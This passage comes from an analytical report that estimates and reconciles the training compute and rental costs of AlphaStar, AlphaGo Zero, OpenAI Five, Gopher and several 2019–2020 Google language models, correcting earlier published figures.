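| The same GPU-hours | V100 rental at $1.50 an hour | 24.6 | $5.3 million |
| The same GPU-hours | V100 rental at $3.75 an hour | 24.6 | $13.3 million |
| The same GPU-hours | Amortised purchase price plus electricity | 24.6 | $2.2 million |
| Cottier, 2022, final run of GPT-3 | Cloud rental, equal to about $3.60 an hour | 26 | $12 million ($5–33 million) |
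| Cottier, 2022, all computing for GPT-3 | About three times the final run | 26 | $49 million ($15–130 million) |
| Cottier, 2022, final run of OPT-175B | A100 prices in 2022 | 147 | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |

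## What did AlphaStar cost to train?

Renting AlphaStar's TPUs at Google's list price would have cost an outside customer about $3.2 million, roughly three times the $1 million in Cotra's baseline. Other estimates range from $0.8 million to $244 million, mostly because of confusion over how many chips make up "a TPU" and how many copies of AlphaStar were training at once.

### The league

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of what the other does. DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the game in two stages. The network first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. It then learned from the results of games it played, through reinforcement learning.

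AlphaGo Zero trained by playing against itself, but this method works badly on its own in StarCraft. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that an agent (a network that plays the game) can keep changing its strategy without becoming harder to beat, because strategy A may beat B and B beat C while A loses to C.

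DeepMind trained a league of 12 agents at the same time, four for each of the game's three playable races. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter that played against the main agents to find their weaknesses, and two league exploiters that looked for strategies no player in the league could beat. The system periodically added copies of the agents to the league as opponents. These copies did no further learning, and almost 900 of them had joined by the end.

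Only the main agents played against the public, and they ended up above 99.8% of ranked human players. The cost of the run also includes the TPU time of the nine exploiters, which was three quarters of the total, because the main agents improved by playing them. DeepMind tested this in a smaller experiment with one race and one map. Main agents that trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

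### The hardware

Vinyals and colleagues wrote that each agent trained on 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days:

12 agents × 32 TPUs × 44 days × 24 hours = 405,504 TPU-hours

This is the league alone, without the imitation stage.

A preliminary version of AlphaStar, which beat two professional players in December 2018 and was presented by DeepMind the following month, used much less hardware per agent. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), it played only one race, and its league ran for 14 days with 16 TPUs for each agent. Each agent therefore used 5,376 TPU-hours, about a sixth of what an agent in the final league used. DeepMind did not say how many agents trained at once, so there is no reliable total for this version.

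### One chip or four?

A third-generation TPU chip has two cores, and Google puts four chips on a board, which makes eight cores. In November 2019 Google's cloud service charged $8 an hour for an eight-core unit, or $2 per chip. The 405,504 TPU-hours could therefore cost:

- $0.81 million, if "a TPU" is one chip at $2 an hour
- $3.24 million, if it is a board of four chips at $8 an hour
- $12.98 million, if it is a board at $32 an hour

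The last figure depends on a mistaken price of $32, which comes from treating $8 as the price of one chip and multiplying it by the four chips on a board. The $8 is the price of the whole board.

A passage on infrastructure in the Nature paper shows that DeepMind trained each agent on 32 TPU boards, not 32 single chips. Each agent had 16 "actors", programs that chose the moves in the practice games, and each actor had a TPU device with eight cores, for a total of 128. A separate "learner", which calculated the changes to the parameters, used another 128 cores. Together they make 256 cores, which is 32 boards, whereas 32 single chips would have had only 64 cores. The learner's batch size fits too, since each core handled four sequences of play at a time and the whole batch was 512 sequences, which takes 128 cores.

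The league ran on 384 boards, or 1,536 chips, and used about 1.6 million chip-hours. A survey, *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), lists the same hardware as 192 third-generation TPUs plus 12 TPUs of 128 cores each. The 192 are the actors' boards and the 12 are the learners, each as large as 16 boards, so both descriptions total 3,072 cores.

Few papers give enough detail for this kind of check. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) estimates that DeepNash, DeepMind's system for the board game Stratego, would cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train at 2025 prices. The estimate is based on 1,024 "TPU nodes" running for two to three months. One of DeepNash's developers recalled the length of the run and the type of TPU from memory. The total comes to about $2 per node-hour, which is the price of a single chip. If each node was a board of eight cores, or four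 chips, the cost would be $12 million to $18 million.

### The published estimates

The Nature paper appeared online on 30 October 2019, and the first estimate followed within days. *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019), an article on the technology news site The Register, multiplied 384 TPUs by 44 days and $8 an hour and got $3,244,032. It counted eight cores per TPU, so it treated each TPU as a board, and $8 an hour is the right price for a board.

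*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same figure, $3,244,032, as the cost for an independent researcher to replicate AlphaStar. Its appendix calls the 32 TPUs "chips" but uses the price of a "v3-8", Google's name for the eight-core unit. The total is right because the TPUs were boards, though the price would have been four times too high for chips.

Cotra's $1 million is close to the single-chip figure of $0.8 million only by coincidence, since it comes from V100 prices rather than TPU-hours. Her estimate is about a third of the board estimate for two reasons. At her price, a V100 gave about twice as much peak speed per dollar as a TPU chip at $2. She also assumed utilisation of a third, but the TPUs reached only about a fifth if her FLOP total is right.

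The highest estimate, $244 million, is in *α^α-Rank* (2019), a paper about ranking game-playing agents that uses AlphaStar to show how expensive such agents are. It puts the computation at 52,425 petaFLOP/s-days (days of computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second), or about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 35 times Cotra's figure. At her rate, that much computation would cost about $35 million. The paper's estimate is higher because it bases the cost on the K80, a much older NVIDIA GPU.

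The paper probably went wrong by counting every saved player as an agent that trained for the whole run. It first appeared in September 2019, before the Nature article, when only the January version was public. DeepMind's charts for that version number the players up to 600:

600 players × 16 TPUs × 14 days × 0.42 petaFLOP/s ≈ 56,400 petaFLOP/s-days

This is within 8% of the paper's total. The dollar figure fits the final league even better, since 900 players on 32 boards each for 44 days would cost $243 million at $8 an hour. That match may be a coincidence, because the paper would have to have changed after the Nature article came out. Both calculations wrongly treat all the players as learning at once. The final league had almost 900 players, but only 12 agents were learning at any time.

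None of these estimates comes to $13 million, so the double-counted price remains a possible mistake without a known author.

| Estimate | What it counts | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-chip reading | 405,504 chip-hours | $2 per chip-hour | $0.8 million |
| Cotra, 2020 | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP on V100s | $1 per GPU-hour | $1 million |
| The Register, 2019 | 405,504 board-hours | $8 per board-hour | $3.2 million |
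| *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, 2022 | 405,504 board-hours | $8 per board-hour | $3.2 million |
| Board reading with the price counted four times | 405,504 board-hours | $32 per board-hour | $13.0 million |
| *α^α-Rank*, 2019 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, probably from counting saved players | K80 rental | $244 million |

### The FLOP count

Each board has a peak speed of 420 trillion FLOP/s. At full speed the league would have performed:

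405,504 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP

The commenter's figure of 2.02 × 10²³ FLOP implies that the TPUs ran at a third of their peak speed. Cotra's 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP implies 21%, close to the 20% that OpenAI measured for GPT-3. Both counts are therefore compatible with the same hardware and differ only in utilisation. If the TPUs had been single chips, Cotra's total would have required 85% of peak speed, which is hard to believe of a system whose chips had to wait for thousands of games.

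Epoch AI's database of notable models has listed a lower figure, about 5.9 × 10²² FLOP. That is about what 384 single chips would perform in 44 days at a third of 123 trillion FLOP/s, the higher of two peak speeds that Google has given for the chip. The gap between this entry and the commenter's figure therefore comes from counting chips rather than boards, with little due to utilisation, and the entry is probably too low by a factor of about four.

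The parameter-based method worked well for GPT-3 but doesn't help choose a utilisation for AlphaStar. AlphaStar has 139 million parameters, and its 12 learners each processed about 50,000 steps of play per second, or 2.3 × 10¹² steps in total over 44 days. At 6 FLOP per parameter per step, this comes to only 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundredth of the commenter's total. This estimate is too low because AlphaStar uses many of its parameters repeatedly within one step, for example by applying the same ones to every unit on the map. It also leaves out the actors, which used half of the TPUs.

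DeepMind did not publish the utilisation, so any estimate from 1.2 × 10²³ to 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP (20% to 33% of peak) is reasonable. The choice does not affect the $3.2 million cost estimate.

### What the $3.2 million leaves out

The largest omission is the computers that ran StarCraft itself. DeepMind played 16,000 matches at once for each agent on ordinary processors (CPUs). According to Vinyals and colleagues, each agent needed roughly 150 CPUs with 28 cores each, which makes 50,400 cores for the league and about 53 million core-hours over 44 days. The machines were "preemptible", meaning the cloud provider rents them out cheaply because it can take them back at any moment. At an assumed 2 cents per core-hour, they would add $1.1 million, a third of the TPU cost. At 10 cents, closer to the price of non-preemptible machines, they would add $5.3 million, more than the TPUs.

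Using this many CPUs was normal for this kind of training. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a much smaller StarCraft system, trained on Tencent's cloud with 13,440 CPU cores and 144 V100 GPUs. An estimate that prices only the accelerator chips leaves out less of the cost for a language model such as GPT-3 than for AlphaStar, because GPT-3 learns from stored text and doesn't need a game running during training.

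The estimate also excludes the experiments and the imitation stage, for which DeepMind did not report the hardware. In the published comparisons of different designs, such as leagues with and without exploiters, DeepMind mostly stopped training after 10¹⁰ steps. That takes 2.3 days at the learner's usual speed and costs about $14,000 per agent at list price. Earlier versions and failed attempts probably cost more than these comparisons, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

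As Google's sister company, DeepMind would have paid far less than the list price, and The Register assumed a steep discount. The chips' depreciation gives a rough lower limit on the cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated a value of $5,276 per chip for this generation, so the 1,536 chips were worth about $8.1 million. At the paper's depreciation rate, they lost about 4% of their value in 44 days, or $0.3 million. The paper's lowest and highest chip values give a loss of between $0.15 million and $0.6 million. Servers, networking, electricity and the game's CPUs would add to this. Going by the paper's manufacturing costs, the servers alone would add about $1,600 to the cost of each chip.

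## What did AlphaGo Zero cost to train?

The best-known estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training cost is $35 million, but it is probably based on four times as many chips as DeepMind used. An outside customer would more likely have paid $5 million to $10 million in early 2018. The run probably used up at most about $1 million of the value of DeepMind's own hardware.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) describes two AlphaGo Zero training runs. The first lasted three days and used 4.9 million games. The second lasted 40 days and used 29 million games and a network twice as deep. This report treats the second as the final run because it produced the strongest version.

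### Why the games cost more than the learning

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a Go position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. To choose each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a promising line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its estimates of the moves that led there. It then chooses among the moves it explored most.

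The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chooses, as well as the winner of the game. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. This cycle starts from random play and uses no human games.

Each position in a game requires up to 1,600 evaluations by the network, while learning from a position takes about as much computation as three evaluations. In the 40-day run, DeepMind drew 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions for learning, or 6.3 billion in total. The games produced about as many positions if they averaged 211 moves, so playing took about 500 times as much computation as learning.

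The neural network was trained on 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers. Over 40 days, the GPUs used about 61,000 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $200,000 even at $3 an hour. Nearly all the cost therefore comes from the TPUs that played the games.

### The $35 million estimate

Dan Huang worked out the unpublished number of TPUs in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* from the number of games and the time per move. For the 40-day run:

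29 million games × 211 moves × 0.8 seconds ≈ 4.9 billion seconds ≈ 1.36 million machine-hours

1.36 million machine-hours × 4 TPUs × $6.50 per TPU-hour ≈ $35.4 million

The three-day run used a smaller network, which took half as long over each move:

4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds ≈ 414 million seconds ≈ 115,000 machine-hours

115,000 machine-hours × 4 TPUs × $6.50 per TPU-hour ≈ $3.0 million

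To fit 115,000 machine-hours into 72 hours, DeepMind would have needed 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs.

DeepMind published the game counts, but the other inputs to the cost estimate are less certain. Although a game could last up to 722 moves, the program could resign lost positions in 90% of games, which shortened play. Assuming an average of 250 moves per game instead of 211 raises the estimate for the 40-day run to $42 million.

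The 0.8 seconds is also inferred. Silver and colleagues wrote that a search of 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, but gave no separate time for the larger network. Dan Huang doubled the figure because that network had twice as many layers. That is reasonable, though the larger run also had a transposition table, which would have saved some evaluations by storing positions the search had already reached by another order of moves. If a search took 0.4 seconds in both runs, the $35 million estimate falls to $17.7 million.

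However, the estimate leaves out the games DeepMind used to test new networks. After every 1,000 batches, DeepMind played the new network against the best one so far in 400 games, and used it to generate further training games only if it won more than 55%. These tests took about 1.2 million games over the 40-day run, which adds 4% to the cost.

### How many TPUs played each game?

The factor of four has the largest effect. Silver and colleagues mention four TPUs only when describing the single machine on which the finished program played its matches. They don't say how many TPUs a training game used.

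Scientific American made a much larger mistake with the same number, writing that AlphaGo Zero's training "involved four TPUs". That can't be right, because four TPUs, each playing one game at a time, would have needed about 39 years to complete the 40-day run. DeepMind's (2017) announcement may have encouraged the confusion by comparing the power consumption of AlphaGo's versions, from 176 GPUs for the earliest to four TPUs for AlphaGo Zero. That comparison covers only the hardware used to play matches.

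Brian Lee made a separate estimate in December 2017, in the blog post *AlphaGo Zero* (2017). He assumed one TPU per game and rounder numbers:

5 million games × 250 moves × 0.4 seconds = 500 million seconds ≈ 6,000 days

The run took three days, so about 2,000 TPUs must have worked in parallel. According to Brian Lee, Aja Huang, a DeepMind co-author of the paper, confirmed this number. He is not the Dan Huang of the $35 million estimate. The confirmation is second-hand, and the post gives neither his words nor the question he answered, but it is the only figure from inside DeepMind.

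If the figure of 2,000 TPUs is right, AlphaGo Zero can't have used four TPUs per game. In groups of four, they would have formed 500 machines, and each machine would have had to finish a game every 26 seconds to play 4.9 million games in three days. At 0.4 seconds a move, each game would have ended after 66 moves, far too early for Go. One TPU per game allows time for 264 moves, which leaves some room above Dan Huang's 211 for the test games and idle chips.

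One chip was also fast enough. In the smaller network, each of the main layers takes 213 million multiplications and as many additions, so evaluating one position takes about 16 billion operations. A search of 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds needs 4,000 evaluations a second, or 65 trillion operations a second. A first-generation TPU peaks at 92 trillion, so one chip would have had to run at about 70% of its peak. That is high, but Google designed the chip for matrix arithmetic, which makes up almost all of the network's computation. Four chips per game would each have run at only 18%.

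If each game used one TPU and Dan Huang's other assumptions stay the same, his estimate for the 40-day run falls from $35.4 million to $8.8 million, and his estimate for the three-day run falls to about $750,000. If DeepMind kept all 2,000 TPUs busy for 40 days, the longer run would cost $12.5 million at the same TPU price.

### Does $6.50 an hour fit these chips?

The speed calculation assumed that the chips were first-generation TPUs. DeepMind's paper doesn't name the generation, but it cites Google's paper on the first one. AlphaZero, the successor DeepMind announced in December 2017, played its training games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs.

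Google kept its first-generation TPUs for its own use, so they never had a rental price. Its price of $6.50 an hour was for a board of four second-generation chips, with a peak of 180 trillion FLOP per second, about twice that of one first-generation TPU. Dan Huang seems to have mixed the two generations. His post compares the power consumption of the three-day run with that of 12,760 human brains, or two per TPU. If a brain uses 20 watts, each TPU uses 40, which is roughly what a first-generation chip draws in operation.

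The $35 million estimate therefore includes the cost of four boards, or 16 second-generation chips, for each game. Together the chips could perform 720 trillion FLOP per second, while the game needed about 65 trillion. An outsider who rented that much hardware would have left more than 90% of its capacity unused.

If each game used one board, the price is about right, because the board would have to reach 37% of its peak speed to keep up, close to the third that OpenAI assumed for GPUs. Scaling the price down to the peak speed of a first-generation chip gives about $3.30 an hour and $4.5 million for the run. But that estimate only holds for a customer whose board runs at more than 70% of its peak speed.

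### OpenAI's count of the computation

The FLOP total gives a second way to estimate the cost, one that doesn't depend on the number of TPUs. OpenAI's 2018 post "AI and Compute" plots AlphaGo Zero on a chart but doesn't give its total in the text. Carey gives the total as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. According to OpenAI's post, its totals count the operations the chips performed, not the number they could have performed at peak speed.

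The design of the network allows a rough check. The larger network needs about 33 billion operations per evaluation:

29 million games × 211 moves × 1,600 simulations × 33 billion FLOP ≈ 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP

This total is twice OpenAI's figure and matches, to the nearest 10²³, the one Epoch AI's database has listed. OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two to three, so the two counts are consistent. The recount is probably somewhat too high, because a simulation that reaches a finished game or a stored position needs no new evaluation.

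The factor of two may have a simpler explanation. Counting each multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation gives 1,880 petaflop/s-days, within about 1% of the chart's figure. OpenAI wrote that it counted them as two operations, so either it departed from that method for AlphaGo Zero or the match is a coincidence. If it did depart from it, AlphaGo Zero used about as much computation as GPT-3, and the largest training runs hardly grew between 2017 and 2020.

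At a third of its peak speed, a second-generation board performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour. At that speed, OpenAI's total takes 744,000 board-hours and costs $4.8 million, and the recount takes about 1.5 million and costs $9.8 million. Both are well above the $1.2 million that Cotra's rate implies, because a dollar bought about four times as much computation on the V100s in her estimate as on Google's boards in March 2018.

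| Estimate for the 40-day run | TPU-hours or board-hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Huang, four TPUs per game | 5.4 million | $6.50 | $35.4 million |
| The same, at 0.4 seconds a move | 2.7 million | $6.50 | $17.7 million |
| 2,000 TPUs for all 40 days | 1.9 million | $6.50 | $12.5 million |
| Recount from the network's design | 1.5 million | $6.50 | $9.8 million |
| One TPU per game | 1.4 million | $6.50 | $8.8 million |
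| OpenAI's FLOP total | 0.7 million | $6.50 | $4.8 million |
| One TPU per game, price scaled to the older chip | 1.4 million | $3.30 | $4.5 million |

### What the hardware cost DeepMind

OpenAI wrote in May 2018 that it believed the largest training runs at the time used hardware that cost "in the single digit millions of dollars to purchase", and that the amortised cost was much lower. This presumably includes AlphaGo Zero, which was among the largest runs on OpenAI's chart.

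A rental bill of $35 million for 40 days would be several times the price of buying the machines. Some of that gap is normal, since a cloud price also covers the provider's profit, buildings and idle chips. The assumed chip count explains more of the gap. Dan Huang's assumptions imply about 5,700 TPUs. To buy that many for less than $10 million, DeepMind would have had to pay under $1,800 each, well below even the manufacturing cost that Cottier and colleagues estimated for a third-generation chip. With 2,000 TPUs, the limit is $5,000 each, which is plausible for a simpler and older chip. OpenAI's remark therefore fits the lower count much better, though it was a belief about other companies' purchases and OpenAI didn't explain it.

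A different figure, $25 million, often appears as the price of a single AlphaGo Zero machine. It comes from *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go*, a Nature news report published the same day as the paper. The report says AlphaGo Zero needed four TPUs, "which Hassabis [DeepMind's chief executive] estimated to be US$25 million of hardware".

Four TPUs cannot have cost $25 million, because each chip would then have cost more than $6 million, over a thousand times what Cottier and colleagues estimated for a later generation. At that price, the 48 TPUs that an earlier AlphaGo used to beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 would have cost $300 million.

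Hassabis was more likely talking about the machines that played the training games. For 2,000 TPUs, $25 million comes to $12,500 each, including servers and networking, somewhat less than the $16,000 or so per GPU that NVIDIA charged for its V100 servers. Carey quotes another press report that supports this reading, in which Hassabis said DeepMind had trained the system on hardware that cost as much as $35 million and that other projects also used. This figure matches Dan Huang's $35 million only by coincidence, since his is a rental cost and this is a purchase price. The two press figures may have the same origin. The pound was worth about $1.32 in October 2017, so a journalist who heard "25 million" from the head of a London company and assumed he meant pounds would have converted it to $33 million. No source confirms this.

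DeepMind did not use the hardware only for AlphaGo Zero. Hassabis later said that DeepMind stopped the run before the program reached its limit because it needed the computers for something else.

The press figures and OpenAI's remark still differ by a factor of at least 2.5, but both imply that the run itself used up little of the hardware's value. At the depreciation rate of Cottier and colleagues, hardware loses about 3.5% of its value in 40 days, which is $0.9–1.2 million on the press figures of $25–35 million and at most $350,000 on OpenAI's single-digit millions. Electricity would have added about $30,000 at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, since DeepMind's power comparison implies about 200 watts per TPU, or some 400 megawatt-hours for 2,000 TPUs over the run.

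Carey's estimate for the final run was higher, at around $3 million. He started from a rental price of $35 million and divided it by ten, his guess at the ratio of Google's cloud prices to its internal costs. Dividing $8.8 million by ten instead gives about $0.9 million, which agrees with the depreciation estimate. Carey's overall figure of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero includes experiments before the final run and is based partly on the $35 million of hardware. He allowed for other projects' use of the machines but still counted most of their purchase price, although DeepMind kept them afterwards. The $10 million is therefore too high for the final run and uncertain for the whole project.

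The experiments are hard to price. Silver and colleagues mention a preliminary run, whose network they used to tune the search, and further tuning before the 40-day run. They also trained several networks to compare designs, but avoided the expense of generating new games by using a fixed set from an earlier run. Nobody outside DeepMind knows how many other runs failed or went unreported.

In the interview *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), the robotics researcher Eric Jang says that KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, cut the computation needed to train a strong Go program from nothing 40-fold, though he wasn't sure whether KataGo was stronger than AlphaGo Zero. The same reduction would lower the $8.8 million rental estimate to about $220,000.

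## What did other large runs of the period cost, and were unpublished ones dearer?

Google's largest published language models of 2019 and 2020 would each have cost an outside customer between about $150,000 and $1.5 million to train, less than GPT-3 or AlphaStar. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2, may have cost more than either, although by OpenAI's count it used less computation. DeepMind appears to have finished a run larger than GPT-3 in late 2020 but did not announce it until a year later. At list prices, that run probably cost less than GPT-3.

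### AI21's price list

In April 2020, a month before OpenAI published GPT-3, Sharir, Peleg and Shoham of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models, estimated training costs in *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) (NLP is natural language processing). They used the company's own data and cloud list prices to cost three sizes of BERT, a language model from Google, trained on 15 gigabytes of Wikipedia and books:

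- 110 million parameters: $2,500 to $50,000
- 340 million parameters: $10,000 to $200,000
- 1.5 billion parameters: $80,000 to $1.6 million

The low end of each estimate is the price of a single run. The high end covers two configurations with ten runs each, so it is always 20 times the low end. The spread therefore reflects how much a team experiments.

Sharir and colleagues also estimated the cost of T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. They estimated that a single run cost "well above $1.3 million" and the whole project perhaps $10 million, assuming two or three runs of the large model and hundreds of small ones. They warned that the estimates had substantial error bars.

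The estimate for the single run looks too high. Patterson and colleagues, who had Google's own measurements, reported that T5 trained on 512 third-generation TPU chips for 20 days in September 2019. Google's list price two months later was $2 per chip-hour:

512 chips × 20 days × 24 hours = 245,760 chip-hours ≈ $0.49 million

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), a paper on a model built from T5, lists a slightly longer run of 528 hours on 1,024 TPU cores (the same 512 chips), which raises the cost only to $0.54 million. Sharir and colleagues did not show their calculation, but GPU prices would produce a similar figure. At the speed OpenAI measured on its V100s, T5's computation would take about 457,000 GPU-hours, which cost $1.3 million at $2.85 an hour, a rate well within Amazon's price range.

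Their $10 million estimate for the project is more plausible. *Primer* (2021), a Google paper on more efficient language models, reports that its smaller T5 models averaged 687.5 chip-days each, or $33,000 at list price. Two hundred such runs would cost $6.6 million, and two or three runs of the large model would bring the total to about $8 million. Many of the small runs were probably shorter, though, so the true figure could be well below $8 million.

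### Google's published runs

Patterson and colleagues recorded the same details for three more Google models, which all trained on 1,024 chips, a full "pod" of third-generation TPUs. Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained for 30 days in December 2019:

1,024 chips × 30 days × 24 hours = 737,280 chip-hours ≈ $1.47 million

Meena had less than a quarter of T5's parameters but took almost three times the computation to train, 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP against 4.05 × 10²², because it processed more text. According to *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Google's paper on Meena, Meena went through its 61 billion training tokens 164 times, about 10 trillion in total. T5 processed one trillion. Patterson and colleagues add that Google stopped training T5 once its accuracy was good enough.

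The other two models are "sparse", meaning each token passes through only a small part of the network. GShard-600B, a translation model with about 600 billion parameters, used 0.25% of them per token. It trained for 3.1 days in April 2020 and cost about $150,000. Switch Transformer had 1.5 trillion parameters and used 0.1% of them per token. It trained for 27 days in October 2020 and cost about $1.33 million. Estimating cost from parameter counts would put both far above GPT-3.

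The four Google runs reached between 28% and 39% of the chips' peak speed, with an average of 35%. Epoch AI assumed 35% for every system in its cost estimates, far above the 20% OpenAI measured for GPT-3.

Google paid much less than list price. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price of a chip by 1.64 to include its server and by 1.23 to include the network. They value a chip of this generation at $5,276, which makes each installed chip worth about $10,600 when new. Each lost about $0.39 of that value an hour. At that rate, training Meena used up about $290,000 of hardware, a fifth of the run's rental cost.

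### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions of the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts its training compute at 770 petaFLOP/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is half of Cotra's figure for AlphaStar.

OpenAI Five's FLOP count covers only the GPUs that adjusted the parameters, which by the paper's rough breakdown accounted for 30% of the money spent. Another 30% went on a similar number of GPUs, which ran the network to choose moves in practice games, 30% on CPUs that ran the game itself, and 10% on everything else. AlphaStar's count includes the TPUs that chose the moves as well. If OpenAI's second group of GPUs did as much computation as the first, OpenAI Five used about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as Cotra's figure for AlphaStar.

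A second run makes it possible to infer the number of GPU-hours. After the match, OpenAI trained a new agent from scratch, called Rerun, between 18 May and 12 July 2019. It processed batches of about 983,000 time steps, and each GPU handled 1,920, so there were 512 GPUs:

512 GPUs × 55 days × 24 hours ≈ 676,000 GPU-hours

Rerun used 150 petaFLOP/s-days of compute. OpenAI Five used 5.1 times as much, so at the same speed per GPU it needed about 3.5 million GPU-hours, or an average of 800 GPUs over its 180 days of training. That average is consistent with the peak of 1,536 GPUs given in the paper.

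At $1 per GPU-hour, the rate Cotra used for V100s, those GPUs would cost $3.5 million. GPT-3 costs $3.6 million at the same rate. If Rerun's GPUs were 30% of the bill, the whole run cost about $11.6 million. The hourly price is the least certain part of this estimate, because Rerun's GPUs averaged about 5.3 trillion FLOP/s each. That speed is typical of the P100, an older NVIDIA chip that Patterson and colleagues measured at 4.7 to 6.7 trillion. At $0.50 an hour, the total for the run falls to $5.8 million.

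It is also debatable whether this was one run. OpenAI kept changing the game version, the network and the list of possible moves, and more than twenty times it transferred the trained parameters to an altered network instead of starting again. Berner and colleagues call the result a single training run, but advise taking its FLOP total "with a large grain of salt". Rerun, which was trained without these transfers, cost about a fifth as much, or some $2.3 million at $1 per GPU-hour, and won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Much of the original cost therefore went toward working out how to train the system.

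The table ranks the runs by computation. It also gives what each run might have cost to rent, but these costs are not a fair ranking because the prices differ from row to row.

| Run | When it ran | FLOP | Rental cost and price used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $5.3 million at $1.50 per GPU-hour |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 1.6–3.3 × 10²³ | $4.8–9.8 million at $6.50 per board-hour |
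| AlphaStar | 2019 | 1.2–2.0 × 10²³ | $3.2 million at $8 per board-hour, without CPUs |
| Meena | December 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ | $1.5 million at $2 per chip-hour |
| Switch Transformer | October 2020 | 8.2 × 10²² | $1.3 million at $2 per chip-hour |
| OpenAI Five | 2018–2019 | 6.7 × 10²², parameter updates only | $11.6 million at $1 per GPU-hour, with CPUs |
| T5 | September 2019 | 4.1 × 10²² | $0.5 million at $2 per chip-hour |
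| GShard-600B | April 2020 | 1.3 × 10²² | $0.15 million at $2 per chip-hour |

### Were there larger runs that nobody had published?

In July 2020, Cotra guessed that proprietary runs had reached 2 to 8 times AlphaStar's compute, or 2.6 × 10²³ to 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3, at 2.4 times AlphaStar, falls at the low end of that range if it counts as proprietary, which is arguable because OpenAI had published the paper but not released the model. Whether anyone had done a run with four or eight times AlphaStar's compute remains an open question.

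Several companies could have afforded a run in Cotra's range, which topped out at $8 million. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, reportedly with a large share in computing credits. On 10,000 V100s at the speed of the GPT-3 run, OpenAI would have needed 49 days to do eight times AlphaStar's computation. Google would have found such a run harder. One TPU pod working at Meena's speed would have taken 70 days for the bottom of the range and more than nine months for the top, so a run of that size had to span several pods. None of the four Google runs above used more than one.

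Cotra's example, a model behind Google Assistant or Google Translate, weakens her case. Google's large published models of those two kinds fell well below her range. The translation model GShard-600B used a tenth of AlphaStar's computation, and the conversation model Meena used slightly less than AlphaStar. These were research models, and Google may have had bigger ones in its products. But a product must answer a vast number of requests, and every extra parameter in use adds to the cost of each answer. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that running trained models takes up 80–90% of machine-learning computing. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their product models small.

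Publication delays were also too short to hide runs that were much larger. Google published T5 and Meena about a month after their runs, GShard-600B after about two months and Switch Transformer after about three. If the computation in the largest run doubles every six months, a three-month delay means that the largest unpublished run uses 1.4 times as much computation as the largest published one. For it to use 2 to 8 times as much, companies would have had to hold their results back for 6 to 18 months.

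DeepMind held back one large model, Gopher, for about a year. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced the 280-billion-parameter language model on 8 December 2021. A commenter on the LessWrong post *DeepMind's Gopher more powerful than GPT-3* wrote that DeepMind had trained it in December 2020. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists its training computation as 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP, exactly what the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives for 325 billion tokens. That is 4.2 times AlphaStar's, and near the middle of Cotra's range. To get past the limit of a single pod, DeepMind split the model across several, as *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes.

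Gopher is good evidence that unpublished runs of this size existed by the end of 2020, but Cotra's guess concerned July. If the commenter's date is right, the run came about five months after her draft. With computation doubling every six months, the largest unpublished run in July would have been a little over half Gopher's size, about the same as GPT-3. The same 2022 list gives Google's chatbot LaMDA 5.54 × 10²³ FLOP, but LaMDA is weaker evidence because Google announced it only in May 2021 and may well have trained it that year.

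Gopher also shows how little the public record can rule out. Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, published their figures in April 2021, probably four months after DeepMind finished Gopher, but did not include it. Companies may have trained other models in 2020 that they never described, which a count of publication delays would miss. Still, no later disclosure covered here supports the upper half of Cotra's range for mid-2020, and GPT-3 is the best-supported candidate for the largest run at that time.

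Gopher was larger than GPT-3 but probably not more expensive. At the speed measured for Meena, Gopher's training would take about 3.6 million chip-hours, or $7.2 million at $2 each, a rate for customers without a long commitment. The equivalent estimate for GPT-3, at Amazon's highest rate, is $13.3 million. Gopher used 74% more computation, but its estimated cost is roughly half as much because a dollar bought about three times as much computation at Google's list price as at Amazon's.

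## How far apart are the estimates, and why?

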